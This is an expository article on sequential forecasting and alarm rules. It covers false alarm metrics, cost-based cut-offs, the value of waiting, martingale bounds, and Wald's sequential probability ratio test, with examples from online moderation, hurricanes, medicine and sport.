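# Alert thresholds and deferred decisions in sequential forecasting

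## Estimating a probability and deciding when to raise an alarm

Sequential forecasting means estimating how likely an event is to happen before a sequence ends, and updating that estimate after every new observation. Weather services do this for hurricanes that may strike a city, fusion laboratories for plasmas that may collapse, and discussion platforms for arguments that may turn abusive. The estimate is usually meant to trigger an action, such as an evacuation or a message to a moderator. Designers must therefore decide how to compute the estimate and what to do each time it changes.

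Editors on a Wikipedia talk page are arguing over the content of an article. A program reads each comment as it appears and can alert a human moderator once. The first three comments are civil, but after the third, the program estimates a 60% probability that the discussion will eventually lead to a personal attack. It can send the alert now or wait for the fourth comment.

Moderators working without a forecasting program face the same choice. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators and found that moderators unsure where a discussion is heading may hold back and keep watching. One would leave a browser tab open and come back to it. Another described moving on and missing the moment when the discussion turned hostile. Moderators who step in early have few options, because Wikipedia's guidelines forbid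 sanctions before an offence. They can only join the conversation or post a reminder about civility. One administrator had found even this ineffective, because editors assume that an uninvolved administrator who turns up is preparing to punish somebody.

### The estimate and the alarm rule

In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) present a game in which players predict whether a discussion will end in an attack. Players see one comment at a time, and after each they either reveal the next or trigger an alert. They win by reading a civil discussion to its end or by triggering the alert before an attack occurs. To play well, they must judge how tense the discussion is and whether to act on that judgment yet. Kim and colleagues call the first task belief estimation and the second decision-making, and they argue that forecasting systems have wrongly treated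 them as one task.

The estimate *p* is the forecaster's probability that the event will eventually occur, given everything observed so far. The alarm rule uses *p* to decide whether to raise the alarm or wait. Two moderators can agree that *p* is 60% and still disagree about whether to raise the alarm, because one of them minds needless interventions more. The rule can also use information other than *p*, such as how the estimate has changed. A prototype by Schluger and colleagues showed moderators an arrow for the latest change in the risk score, and one moderator planned to inspect discussions whose score was rising and perhaps skip those whose score was falling.

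Most systems use a much simpler rule, the fixed cut-off, and raise the alarm the first time *p* exceeds a constant *T*. According to Kim and colleagues, every earlier model for forecasting personal attacks in discussions worked this way, no matter how sophisticated the network that produced *p*.

Deciding when to act is hard because the forecaster does not know when the event will come, or when the sequence will end without it. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) named this problem the unknown horizon. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided it. Some gave their models everything up to the event, which requires knowing when the event happens. Others made a single forecast from a fixed window, often the opening comments of a conversation. A short window misses whatever develops later, and a long one may already contain the attack being forecast. Without either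 method, the forecaster must choose between raising an alarm and waiting after every comment, and any comment may be the last one before the attack.

### From many estimates to one verdict

A forecaster can make up to ten estimates for a discussion of ten comments, but the discussion either contains an attack or does not. To score the forecaster, researchers have to reduce its estimates to one verdict per discussion. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil use a rule that has become standard for this task. If the estimate exceeds the cut-off after any comment, the whole discussion counts as predicted to derail, even if later estimates fall below the cut-off.

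Suppose the estimates run 0.15, 0.30, 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, the cut-off is 0.6, and the discussion ends politely. Four of the five estimates were on the right side of the cut-off, so a score computed comment by comment would look good. But the discussion as a whole counts as a false alarm, because the third estimate had already triggered a message to the moderator. Each further comment would have given the estimate another chance to cross the cut-off.

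Each sequence gets one verdict, so there are four possible outcomes. This table uses invented counts for 1,000 discussions, 100 of which contain an attack.

| | An attack occurs (100) | The discussion stays civil (900) |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate crosses the cut-off at least once, before any attack | True positive: 75 | False positive, or false alarm: 90 |
| The estimate does not cross in time | False negative, or missed event: 25 | True negative: 810 |

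Recall is the share of sequences with the event in which an alarm came before the event, here 75 out of 100, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sequences without the event in which an alarm went off at any point, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Many papers call it the false positive rate. Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by the event. The forecaster raised 165 alarms and 75 were right, so precision is about 45%.

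Precision depends heavily on how common the event is, while recall and the false alarm rate need not. If recall stays at 75% and the false alarm rate at 10%, but half of the 1,000 discussions now contain an attack, the forecaster raises 375 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Precision rises to 88%, although the forecaster is no better. This matters when reading published results because researchers often test on balanced data. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil did so, and warned that real derailments are rare enough to call for a stricter cut-off.

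The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* distinguishes the false alarm rate from the false alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that were wrong, or one minus precision. The two are easy to confuse but can differ widely. In the invented example, the rate is 10% and the ratio is 55%. Figures about hurricanes often concern the ratio. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* modelled storm movements from historic tracks and found that officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a strike must also accept that at least 76% of evacuations will be false alarms. In the terms used here, recall of at least 90% means precision of at most 24%.

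Lead time is how long before the event the alarm came, whether measured in comments, hours or seconds. Kim and colleagues call their version the "horizon", which is unrelated to the unknown horizon. They average it over true positives only, so a forecaster that catches a few attacks very early and misses the rest can still have an excellent average lead time. Requiring a longer lead time means deciding earlier, when less is known. Regnier (2020) found in *What Is Six Hours Worth?* that for hurricanes in some regions, each six-hour reduction in the lead time that decision makers need can cut false alarms by more than 10%.

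Fields differ in how they count alarms. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) covers disruptions in tokamaks, machines that confine hot plasma in a magnetic field. A disruption is a sudden failure of that confinement. An alarm counts as correct only if it comes at least a set time before the disruption, and duplicate alarms count as false. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) allows several correct alarms for one event if each falls within a set period before it. Repeats are worth little if a moderator needs only one alert. *Early Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2020) cites Fawcett and Provost's point that a second alarm on the same sequence may add no value, and so counts an event as detected after one correct alarm.

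### The cut-off for a single decision

One way to set *T* is to pick a tolerable false alarm rate and find the threshold that produces it. The tokamak study does this, using separate data to choose a threshold at which about 1% of runs without a disruption set off any alarm. Decision theory instead bases the choice on how much harm the errors do.

Suppose the forecaster gets exactly one chance to decide. It has an estimate *p*, it must either raise the alarm or stay silent for good, and correct decisions cost nothing. A false alarm costs *F* and a missed event costs *M*. If the forecaster raises the alarm, it pays *F* in the cases where no event was coming, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it stays silent, it pays *M* in the cases where the event comes, for an expected cost of *pM*. The alarm is the cheaper action when

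(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and therefore

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a needless message to the moderator is as bad as a missed attack, then *F* = *M* and the cut-off is 0.5. If a missed attack is nine times as bad, then *M* = 9*F* and the cut-off falls to 0.1. The forecaster should then send the alert even when it estimates that a peaceful ending is much more likely than an attack. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. The cut-off rises above 0.5 when false alarms are worse than misses. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for correcting probability estimates, assumes false alarms are four times as bad and gets a cut-off of 0.8. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of *F* to *M*, so neither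 needs a dollar value.

Acting on a correct alarm can also cost money. Boarding up a house, for example, costs the same whether or not the hurricane arrives. Weather forecasters usually write the rule for such cases as protecting when *C* < *pL*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of protection and *L* is the loss it would prevent. This is the same cut-off as *F*/(*F* + *M*), because a false alarm wastes *C*, so *F* = *C*, and a miss costs *L* but saves *C*, so *M* = *L* − *C*.

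The derivation treats *p* as a real probability, but a model's output may not be one. Estimates are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% estimate end in the event. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 for discussions of which only 40% derail. If *F* = *M*, the rule sends an alert for all of them, although sending none would have led to a smaller loss. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if a decision maker sees only the model's output, and that output is calibrated, no rule based on the output has a lower expected loss than the cut-off *F*/(*F* + *M*). The output does not need to equal the true probability for each individual case.

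Calibration alone does not make a model useful. On a site where 10% of discussions derail, a program that assigned 10% to every discussion would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish riskier discussions from safer ones. A badly calibrated model can still be useful if it ranks riskier cases above safer ones. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and old family of models, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank cases correctly, and recommends choosing a cut-off for them by testing different values on data.

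### The option of deciding later

If the program on the talk page stays silent after the third comment, it can still send the alert after the fourth, provided the attack has not come by then. The formula does not account for this option to wait, because its derivation assumes that the only alternative to an alarm now is never raising one.

*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that, in decision theory, the possible decisions need not match the possible outcomes, and gives abstaining as an example. But waiting cannot be assigned a fixed loss, because the loss depends on what the next comment shows and what the forecaster then does about it.

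A forecaster that waits can always stay silent to the end, with an expected loss of *pM*. If watching adds no loss, waiting and then deciding well has an expected loss of at most *pM*, and possibly much less. The single-decision threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*), is therefore the lowest estimate at which an alarm can make sense. Above it, an alarm is better than permanent silence but may still be worse than reading one more comment.

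Officials preparing for a hurricane receive a new forecast every six hours, so they can wait before deciding whether to protect. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr therefore replaced the choice "protect or don't protect" with "protect or wait", and subtracted from the expected loss *pL* an allowance for being able to decide later. Their model also includes a penalty for delay, since preparation costs more as the storm gets closer. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) gives worked examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. It estimates that a decision maker who plans for future forecasts saves up to 8% compared with one who applies the single-decision rule afresh at every update, even if the forecasts are no better.

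Optimal stopping, the general theory of such choices, grew out of Abraham Wald's work on statistical testing in the 1940s. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a problem by a sequence of random observations, whose joint distribution the decision maker knows, and a reward or loss for stopping at each point. A stopping rule determines when to stop based only on the observations so far. A fixed cut-off on *p* is one of many such rules.

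*Knowing When to Stop* (American Scientist, 2009) shows how to find the best rule when there is a last day, using the example of a company that must buy next week's energy on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Monday's price is 100, and Tuesday's will be 110 or 90 with equal chances. If Tuesday's price is 110, the expected price on Wednesday is 105, so the company should wait. If it is 90, Wednesday's price is equally likely to be 100 or 85, which averages 92.5, so the company should buy on Tuesday. If the company waits on Monday, it therefore expects to pay (105 + 90)/2 = 97.5, which is less than 100. The value of waiting is the expected cost of acting now minus the expected cost of deciding after the next observation. It is 2.5 on Monday, and on Tuesday it is 5 if the price is 110 and −2.5 if the price is 90.

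This method, backward induction, starts from the last step, here Wednesday, which a forecaster with an unknown horizon can't identify. A common approximation is to look one step ahead and stop as soon as stopping now is at least as good as taking one more observation and then stopping. Ferguson's chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that continuing is optimal whenever this rule continues, provided an optimal rule exists, but that the rule can stop too soon. For example, if the guaranteed rewards for stopping are 1 now, 0 at the next step and 2 at the one after, the rule stops now and gets 1, although waiting two steps would yield 2. When the last step is known, the one-step rule is optimal if, once it calls for stopping, it would do so at every later step whatever the observations. Discussions in which tempers can cool may not meet this condition, because a single conciliatory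 reply may lower the estimate enough to make waiting better again.

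## Why repeated checks against one cut-off produce false alarms

A forecaster that compares its estimate with a fixed cut-off after every observation can raise false alarms for three reasons. First, a single large random error can push the estimate over the cut-off. Second, the probability of the event may rise past the cut-off and then fall back. Third, the estimate may be high enough to justify an alarm if this were the last chance to raise one, even though waiting for one more observation would be better. A more accurate model reduces the random errors but doesn't fix the other two problems, which can occur even when every estimate is correct.

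### Random errors in the estimate

Suppose a discussion has a constant 40% probability of ending in an attack. After each comment, the program's estimate is 0.40 plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The estimate crosses a cut-off of 0.65 when the error exceeds 0.25, or 1.67 standard deviations, which happens about 4.8% of the time.

If the errors at different comments are independent, the probability that ten estimates in a row stay below the cut-off is 0.952¹⁰, or about 61%. The program therefore sends an alert in 39% of such discussions. This rises to 62% with 20 checks and 91% with 50.

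The program's errors are unrelated to how a discussion ends, so if every attack comes after the tenth comment, it flags 39% of the discussions that turn nasty and 39% of those that stay civil. Only 40% of its alerts precede an attack, the same share a moderator would get by picking discussions at random.

Statisticians studied the same accumulation in medical trials, where researchers may test for a difference between two treatments repeatedly as results come in. The usual test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments were equally good. Researchers call the difference significant when the p-value is below 5%, so a single test of two equally good treatments gives a false positive 5% of the time. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often false positives occur when researchers test after every new observation and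 stop at the first significant result. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced their table for yes-or-no outcomes by simulating 10,000 trials per entry. About 6% of the trials gave a false positive within 10 observations, 17% within 50, 23% within 100 and 26% within 150.

The chance of a false positive rises more slowly than in the ten-comment example because each test reuses all the earlier data. Ten independent tests would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulated ten tests on accumulating data, one after every 30 patients, and got 19%. McPherson had published nearly the same figure in 1974, in a two-page note for doctors. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) traces the note's influence on later trial methods.

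Errors in successive forecasts about the same discussion are usually correlated. A program that misreads an editor's sarcasm in the third comment still has that comment in its input at the eighth. Suppose half of the error variance is common to all ten estimates and the other half is independent. The chance of at least one crossing then drops from 39%, the figure for fully independent errors, to about 24%. If all of the error were common, the chance would stay at 4.8% however often the program checked. Correlation doesn't change each estimate's chance of crossing the cut-off, but it concentrates the crossings in fewer discussions.

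Raising the cut-off compensates for the extra checks. In the example with independent errors, a cut-off of about 0.79 brings the chance of any crossing in ten checks back to 4.8%. McPherson calculated that researchers who plan ten tests must require a p-value below 1.07% each time to keep the overall error at 5%. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, gives about 1.6% for five tests and 2.9% for two. Skovlund also says that researchers should fix the maximum number of tests in advance, which a forecaster with an unknown horizon can't do.

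The cut-off can also change from one check to the next. Skovlund applied two corrections to data from 350 breast cancer patients, as if three analyses had been planned. Both corrections keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. After four years the p-value was 0.0114. The first correction uses a cut-off of 0.022 at every analysis and would have ended the trial there. The second, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, starts with a very low cut-off and raises it at later analyses. Its cut-off at four years was 0.0006, so the trial would have continued to the next analysis at seven years.

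Independent errors rarely repeat, so another remedy is to require several crossings close together. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* reports a false alarm rate of about 20% when a single hourly estimate above 0.5 could raise an alarm, and about 3% when the system required several within a set period. Recall fell from 93% to 88%. Some of the brief crossings may have been accurate, since a patient's real risk can also rise for an hour and subside.

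Random errors also distort the estimate reported with an alarm. In the ten-comment example, every alert shows the moderator an estimate above 0.65 for a discussion whose true probability is 0.40. Trials that stop early have the same problem. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation in which the true effect of a treatment was 0.35, but the average estimate from trials that reached significance was 0.53.

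### Correct estimates that rise and fall

Now suppose that after each comment, the program's estimate is exactly the probability of an attack given everything in the discussion so far. Such estimates form a martingale, meaning the average of the possible next values, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current value. If the next estimate would be 0.6 on average, the evidence already available would justify 0.6 now.

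A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob extends this from the next estimate to the estimate at the moment of stopping, whatever the stopping rule, as long as the rule uses only what the forecaster has seen. Start at *p*₀ and follow the estimate until it first reaches the cut-off *c* or the outcome is known. When the outcome is known, the estimate becomes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average value at stopping must still be *p*₀. Sequences that reach the cut-off contribute at least *c* each, and the rest contribute 0. Therefore

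*p*₀ ≥ *c* × P(the estimate ever reaches *c*),

and the probability of ever reaching the cut-off is at most *p*₀/*c*. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work by Jean Ville in 1939.

The limit on the false alarm rate follows in one more step. Every sequence with the event ends at 1, so it reaches *c* eventually, even if only when the event happens. These sequences make up a share *p*₀ of the total. Subtracting them from *p*₀/*c* leaves the sequences that reached the cut-off without the event, and dividing by 1 − *p*₀ gives

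false alarm rate ≤ *p*₀(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *p*₀)).

If estimates start at *p*₀ = 0.5 and the cut-off is *c* = 0.65, at most 77% of discussions reach the cut-off. Discussions with an attack account for 50 of those 77 percentage points, and civil discussions account for the other 27. Since half of all discussions are civil, the false alarm rate can be at most 54%. If only 5% of discussions contain an attack and the estimates start at 0.05, the same cut-off limits the false alarm rate to 2.8%. A forecaster whose estimates are correct in both settings can therefore have a much higher false alarm rate on a balanced test set than on a site where attacks are rare.

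This result also follows from the odds of an attack. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.65 means odds of about 1.86. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that, in a test between two hypotheses, the odds in favour of the false one are a martingale. In discussions that will stay civil, the odds of an attack therefore start at 1 and do not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that they ever reach 1.86 is at most 1/1.86, or about 54%.

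The number of checks does not appear in the formula, so a program with correct estimates stays under the ceiling even if it checks a thousand times. Repeated p-values have no such limit. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that, in most typical situations, a researcher who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below 5% is certain to get a false positive eventually. The usual test compares the observed difference with the random variation expected at the current sample size. When there is no real difference, the result keeps fluctuating by about the same amount however much data arrives. A correct probability estimate instead settles towards 0 as evidence against the event builds up, and crossings become rarer.

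The actual rate is often below the ceiling. Suppose the first comment moves the estimate from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, and the next one settles the matter. Half of the discussions cross 0.65, and a fifth of those stay civil. These are 10% of all discussions and 20% of the civil ones, so the false alarm rate is 20%. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) derives an exact correction for such cases. By its formula, 23 points of the difference between the 54% ceiling and the 20% rate arise because the estimate jumped past 0.65 to 0.8, where alarms are more reliable. The other 11 arise from attacks that came while the estimate was at 0.2. In sequential statistics, jumps past the threshold often matter little, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice. They matter more when a single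 comment can change the estimate a lot. If the estimate moves continuously, the false alarm rate equals the ceiling.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner study live win probabilities in sport, where a false alarm is a team that looked certain to win but lost. In November 2019, ESPN gave the Chicago Bulls a 96.9% chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers, and the Bulls lost 118–112. Such collapses are less remarkable than they look. If neither team starts above 90% and the probabilities are correct and move continuously, the eventual loser will have reached 90% at some point in one game out of nine. If the threshold is 65% and both teams start below it, the eventual loser will have reached it in 54% of games. Similarly, for contests with many entrants, *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (2012) uses the result that if all entrants start below a probability *b*, the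 average number who reach it is 1/*b*. At 65%, that is 1.54 entrants, of whom only one can win.

When a correct estimate first reaches 0.65, the event follows at least 65% of the time, whereas the noisy program's alarms in the ten-comment example were right 40% of the time. Designers can therefore look for errors by comparing the estimates at first crossings with what happened next. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner did this for ESPN's win probabilities from the 2018–2024 seasons. Basketball teams that reached 95% lost 6.5% of the time, whereas the estimates implied 4.2%. The gap in American football was smaller, at 1.3 percentage points, and could have been chance.

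Earlier research found ESPN's basketball probabilities broadly calibrated update by update. Ordinary calibration concerns all the cases that receive a given estimate, such as 95%, at any point. The ceiling on false alarms holds only if the estimate is right given everything observed so far, including that it has just crossed the cut-off for the first time, so a model can pass the ordinary calibration test and still produce too many false alarms.

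Errors also make an estimate move too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses Augenblick and Rabin's result that the squared changes in any correctly updated probability *p* add up, on average, to the fall in its uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). An estimate that starts at 0.40 has an uncertainty of 0.24, so its squared changes can total at most 0.24 on average, however long the sequence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests whether AI agents update their beliefs consistently, notes that independent errors add twice their variance to each squared change. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 add 0.045 per step, or about 0.41 over the nine steps between ten estimates. The designer could detect this excess movement without knowing how any of the discussions ended.

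Whether repeated checks do harm depends partly on which error rate matters. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), a paper on experiments that compare two versions of a website, calls the interpretation of a result unbiased if it holds whether or not analysts monitor continuously. The statement "at least 65% of alarms at this cut-off are right" meets that standard if the estimates are correct, but it does not guarantee that few civil discussions will set off an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) warns that Bayesian methods, which report probabilities of this kind, are not designed to control the false positive rate.

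Acting at *c* produces some false alarms even when the estimates are correct. If 54% is too high, the designer can raise the cut-off to 0.9, which lowers the ceiling to 11%, but some alerts will then come later and some attacks will come before any alert. Recalibrating estimates that are already correct won't reduce false alarms, but more informative data can, because estimates that jump quickly to 0.95 or 0.05 spend little time near the cut-off.

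### The chance to decide later

Whether an alarm at 0.65 is premature depends on two things that the estimate *p* does not determine. One is the risk of waiting, *q*, which is the probability that the attack comes before the next chance to send an alert. The other is how much the next comment is likely to reveal.

With the same costs *F* and *M* as in the single-decision rule, let *V*(*p*) be the lowest expected cost the forecaster can achieve from the current position. Then

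*V*(*p*) = min{(1 − *p*)*F*, *qM* + (1 − *q*)E[*V*(*p*′)]}.

The first term is the expected cost of an alarm now, and the second is the expected cost of waiting. If the forecaster waits, the event comes first with probability *q* and costs *M*. Otherwise the forecaster receives a new estimate *p*′ and faces the same choice, with expected cost *V*(*p*′). E is the average over the possible values of *p*′. The recursion ends at the last opportunity, where *V*(*p*) is the smaller of (1 − *p*)*F* and *pM*, as in the single-decision rule.

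The two probabilities *p* and *q* constrain each other. The event either comes before the next opportunity or might come later, so *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)E[*p*′], where *p*′ is the estimate at the next opportunity if the event hasn't happened by then. If *p* is 0.65 and *q* is 0.05, *p*′ averages 0.63 after a comment without an attack. If *q* is 0.30, it averages 0.50, because a comment without an attack is then stronger evidence that none is coming.

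When *p* = 0.65 and *F* = *M* = 1, the single-decision cut-off is 0.5, so under the rule from the previous section the forecaster raises an alarm, with an expected loss of 0.35. Suppose instead that the forecaster can wait for the next comment, which will move the estimate to either 0.9 or 0.2 and bring the last chance to act. It should then raise the alarm if the estimate is 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.1, and stay silent if it is 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.2.

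Imagine 1,000 discussions in this position with *q* = 0.05. Sending every alert now causes 350 false alarms and no missed attacks. If the forecaster waits, 50 attacks happen before it can act. In the remaining 950 discussions, the forecast rises to 0.9 in about 586 and falls to 0.2 in about 364. Alerting at 0.9 causes 59 false alarms, and staying silent at 0.2 misses 73 attacks. Waiting therefore produces 182 errors in total, or about 0.18 per discussion. It cuts false alarms from 350 to 59 but misses 123 attacks, which is worthwhile when the two errors are equally bad.

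With *q* = 0.30, waiting is a mistake. The forecaster misses 300 attacks before the next comment arrives and makes another 110 errors afterwards, for a loss of 0.41. Waiting breaks even at *q* ≈ 0.23.

A low risk from waiting isn't enough to justify waiting either. Suppose *q* is 0.05 again, but the next comment gives no information about the outcome except that no attack has come yet. The forecaster will then send the same alerts one comment later. It makes the same 350 false alarms and also misses 50 attacks, for a loss of 0.40.

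| Next comment | Risk of waiting, *q* | Cost of alarm now | Cost of waiting | Value of waiting | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate to 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 | Wait |
| Moves the estimate to 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 | −0.06 | Raise the alarm |
| Uninformative | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 | Raise the alarm |

The estimate is 0.65 in all three cases, so a fixed cut-off leads to the same decision in each. Moving the cut-off does not help, because at 0.6 the forecaster acts too soon in the first case, and at 0.7 the forecaster acts too late in the other two.

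When more than one check remains, the forecaster has to work out *V*(*p*′) from later values, which usually requires a computer. *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, by Frazier and Yu, solves a related problem. An observer sees a series of ones and zeros from a source that produces ones either 45% or 55% of the time, and must say which before a random deadline. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, a small amount for each step of delay and, in the standard setting, 2 for missing the deadline. The best policy is to answer as soon as the probability that the rate is 55% passes an upper or a lower threshold. The thresholds move towards each other over time, so the observer should accept weaker evidence as the deadline becomes more likely. If the average deadline stays at 40 steps but becomes less predictable, the observer should answer earlier. With no deadline, both thresholds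 are constant, and this is one of the situations in which a fixed cut-off is the best rule.

Frazier and Yu assume that the longer the observer has waited, the more likely the deadline is to arrive soon. In some discussions, the danger may instead be greatest in the first angry exchange and fall afterwards, in which case steadily narrowing thresholds need not be optimal. Frazier and Yu also assume that the deadline is unrelated to the correct answer. When forecasting attacks, the two are related, because an attack can end the forecaster's chance to act only in discussions that contain one. *Stopping problems with an unknown state* (2022) allows for this dependence. In its example, the process can continue forever in one state but ends at a random time in the other, so the fact that it is still running is evidence about which state is true.

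### Cut-offs on sequences of different lengths

The unknown horizon matters because the time until the event affects *q* and the length of the sequence determines how many checks the forecaster makes. A cut-off tuned on one collection of sequences therefore depends on the event times and sequence lengths in that collection.

Suppose a designer chooses a cut-off that gives a 10% false alarm rate on civil discussions of ten comments, and errors are independent across comments. On discussions of 40 comments, the same cut-off gives a 34% rate. On discussions of three comments it gives 3%, so the designer could have used a lower cut-off there and caught more attacks without exceeding 10%. A validation set that mixes lengths gives one average rate, which may be far off for both short and long discussions. The same problem applies to any forecaster with a single cut-off tuned on past data, including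 forecasters of personal attacks.

Length matters less when the estimates are correct, because discussions of every length have the same ceiling if they start from the same probability. But a short discussion gives the estimate few chances to reach the cut-off, while a long one with many small changes can come close to the ceiling. The ceiling also rises with the starting probability, so it is higher for long discussions if they derail more often than short ones.

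*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* simulated 10,000 comparisons of two identical web pages. Recomputing an ordinary p-value at regular intervals pushed the false positive rate towards 100%. A method designed for a fixed number of visitors had a false positive rate of exactly 5% at that number, but analysts can't continue the test past it.

Some methods remain valid however long the test runs. They track a measure of evidence that starts at 1 and does not grow on average when there is no effect. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested such a method on simulated surveys with no real effect, checking after every 10 respondents from 100 up to 2,500. The false positive rate stayed below 5%, while ordinary p-values produced far more false positives. But a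 threshold that holds for any length is stricter than short sequences need, so the test misses more real effects. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) show in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* how to calculate a lower threshold for sequences of up to *N* observations, and warn that it may lose control of false positives after that.

Checking more often has a similar effect to running for longer. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* simulated alarms for surgical patients from a score based on their vital signs. With the same cut-off, scoring over one-minute windows produced 31 alarms per patient per day, while two-hour windows produced 0.8 but caught fewer complications. A hospital that moves a cut-off from occasional measurements to a continuous sensor should expect many more alarms.

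Unequal lengths also make published false alarm figures hard to compare. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, a study of warnings before emergency resuscitation calls, suggests dividing the number of false alarms by the length of the recording, so that 10 in one hour count the same as 100 in ten hours. This corrects for the number of checks but not for the risk of waiting. Suppose a designer sets a cut-off of 0.7 using slow discussions, where *q* is 0.05 and waiting at 0.65 is the better choice. If the site later hosts faster arguments with *q* = 0.30, the program will still wait at 0.65, and in 300 out of every 1,000 such discussions the attack will come before the program can act on the next comment.

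## Factory inspection and change detection, where a constant cut-off is optimal

A fixed cut-off does badly when the same estimate should lead to an alarm at one moment and to waiting at another. This never happens on some production lines, because every part costs the same to inspect and is equally informative, and there is no deadline. For two problems of this kind, mathematicians have proved that no rule beats constant cut-offs on a probability.

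### Inspecting a batch

A factory receives large batches of parts. Suppose 5% of the parts are defective in a good batch and 15% in a bad one. An inspector tests parts one at a time and wants to accept the good batches and reject the bad ones without testing more parts than necessary.

Fixing the sample size in advance wastes effort on batches that are obviously good or bad. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes a 1929 improvement by Dodge and Romig, in which the inspector draws a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. Abraham Wald let the inspector decide after every part whether to continue sampling. *Testing randomness* (2019) dates Wald's design, the sequential probability ratio test, to April 1943. Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

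The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the batch is bad divided by their probability if it is good. The ratio starts at 1. A defective part is three times as probable in a bad batch, so it multiplies the ratio by 3. A sound part multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. The inspector rejects the batch when the ratio reaches an upper boundary *B*, accepts it when the ratio falls to a lower boundary *A*, and otherwise keeps sampling.

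The boundaries follow from the error rates the factory will tolerate. Suppose it is willing to reject 5% of good batches and accept 10% of bad ones. Every series of results that ends in rejection has a ratio of at least *B*, so it is at least *B* times as probable from a bad batch as from a good one. The same holds when the probabilities of all such series are added up, so the probability of rejecting a bad batch, 0.90, must be at least *B* times the probability of rejecting a good one, 0.05. This gives *B* = 0.90/0.05 = 18. The same argument for acceptance gives *A* = 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

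If two of the first five parts are defective, the ratio is about 6.4 and the inspector continues. If the sixth is also defective, the ratio rises to 19.3 and the inspector rejects the batch. If every part is sound, the inspector accepts the batch after the 21st.

In this example the ratio went past 18 without equalling it. Such overshoot makes the actual error rates differ somewhat from the targets. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives inequalities that limit these rates to at most 1/18, or 5.6%, for good batches and 10.5% for bad ones. The inspector tests about 40 parts on average, whether the batch is good or bad. With a sample size fixed in advance, the inspector would need 77 parts to meet the same two targets.

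Each boundary on the ratio corresponds to a cut-off on the probability that the batch is bad, because the odds that it is bad equal the odds before testing multiplied by the ratio. If half of all batches are bad, the odds start at 1, and the boundaries correspond to probabilities of 18/19 = 0.947 and 0.105/1.105 = 0.095. If only one batch in ten is bad, the same boundaries correspond to 0.667 and 0.012. In both cases the cut-offs stay constant throughout the inspection.

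Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as these needs fewer observations on average, for either good or bad batches. The MIT notes call the result "unexpectedly strong" because it rules out a test that saves parts on good batches by using more on bad ones. But the result concerns averages, and some batches will take well over 77 parts.

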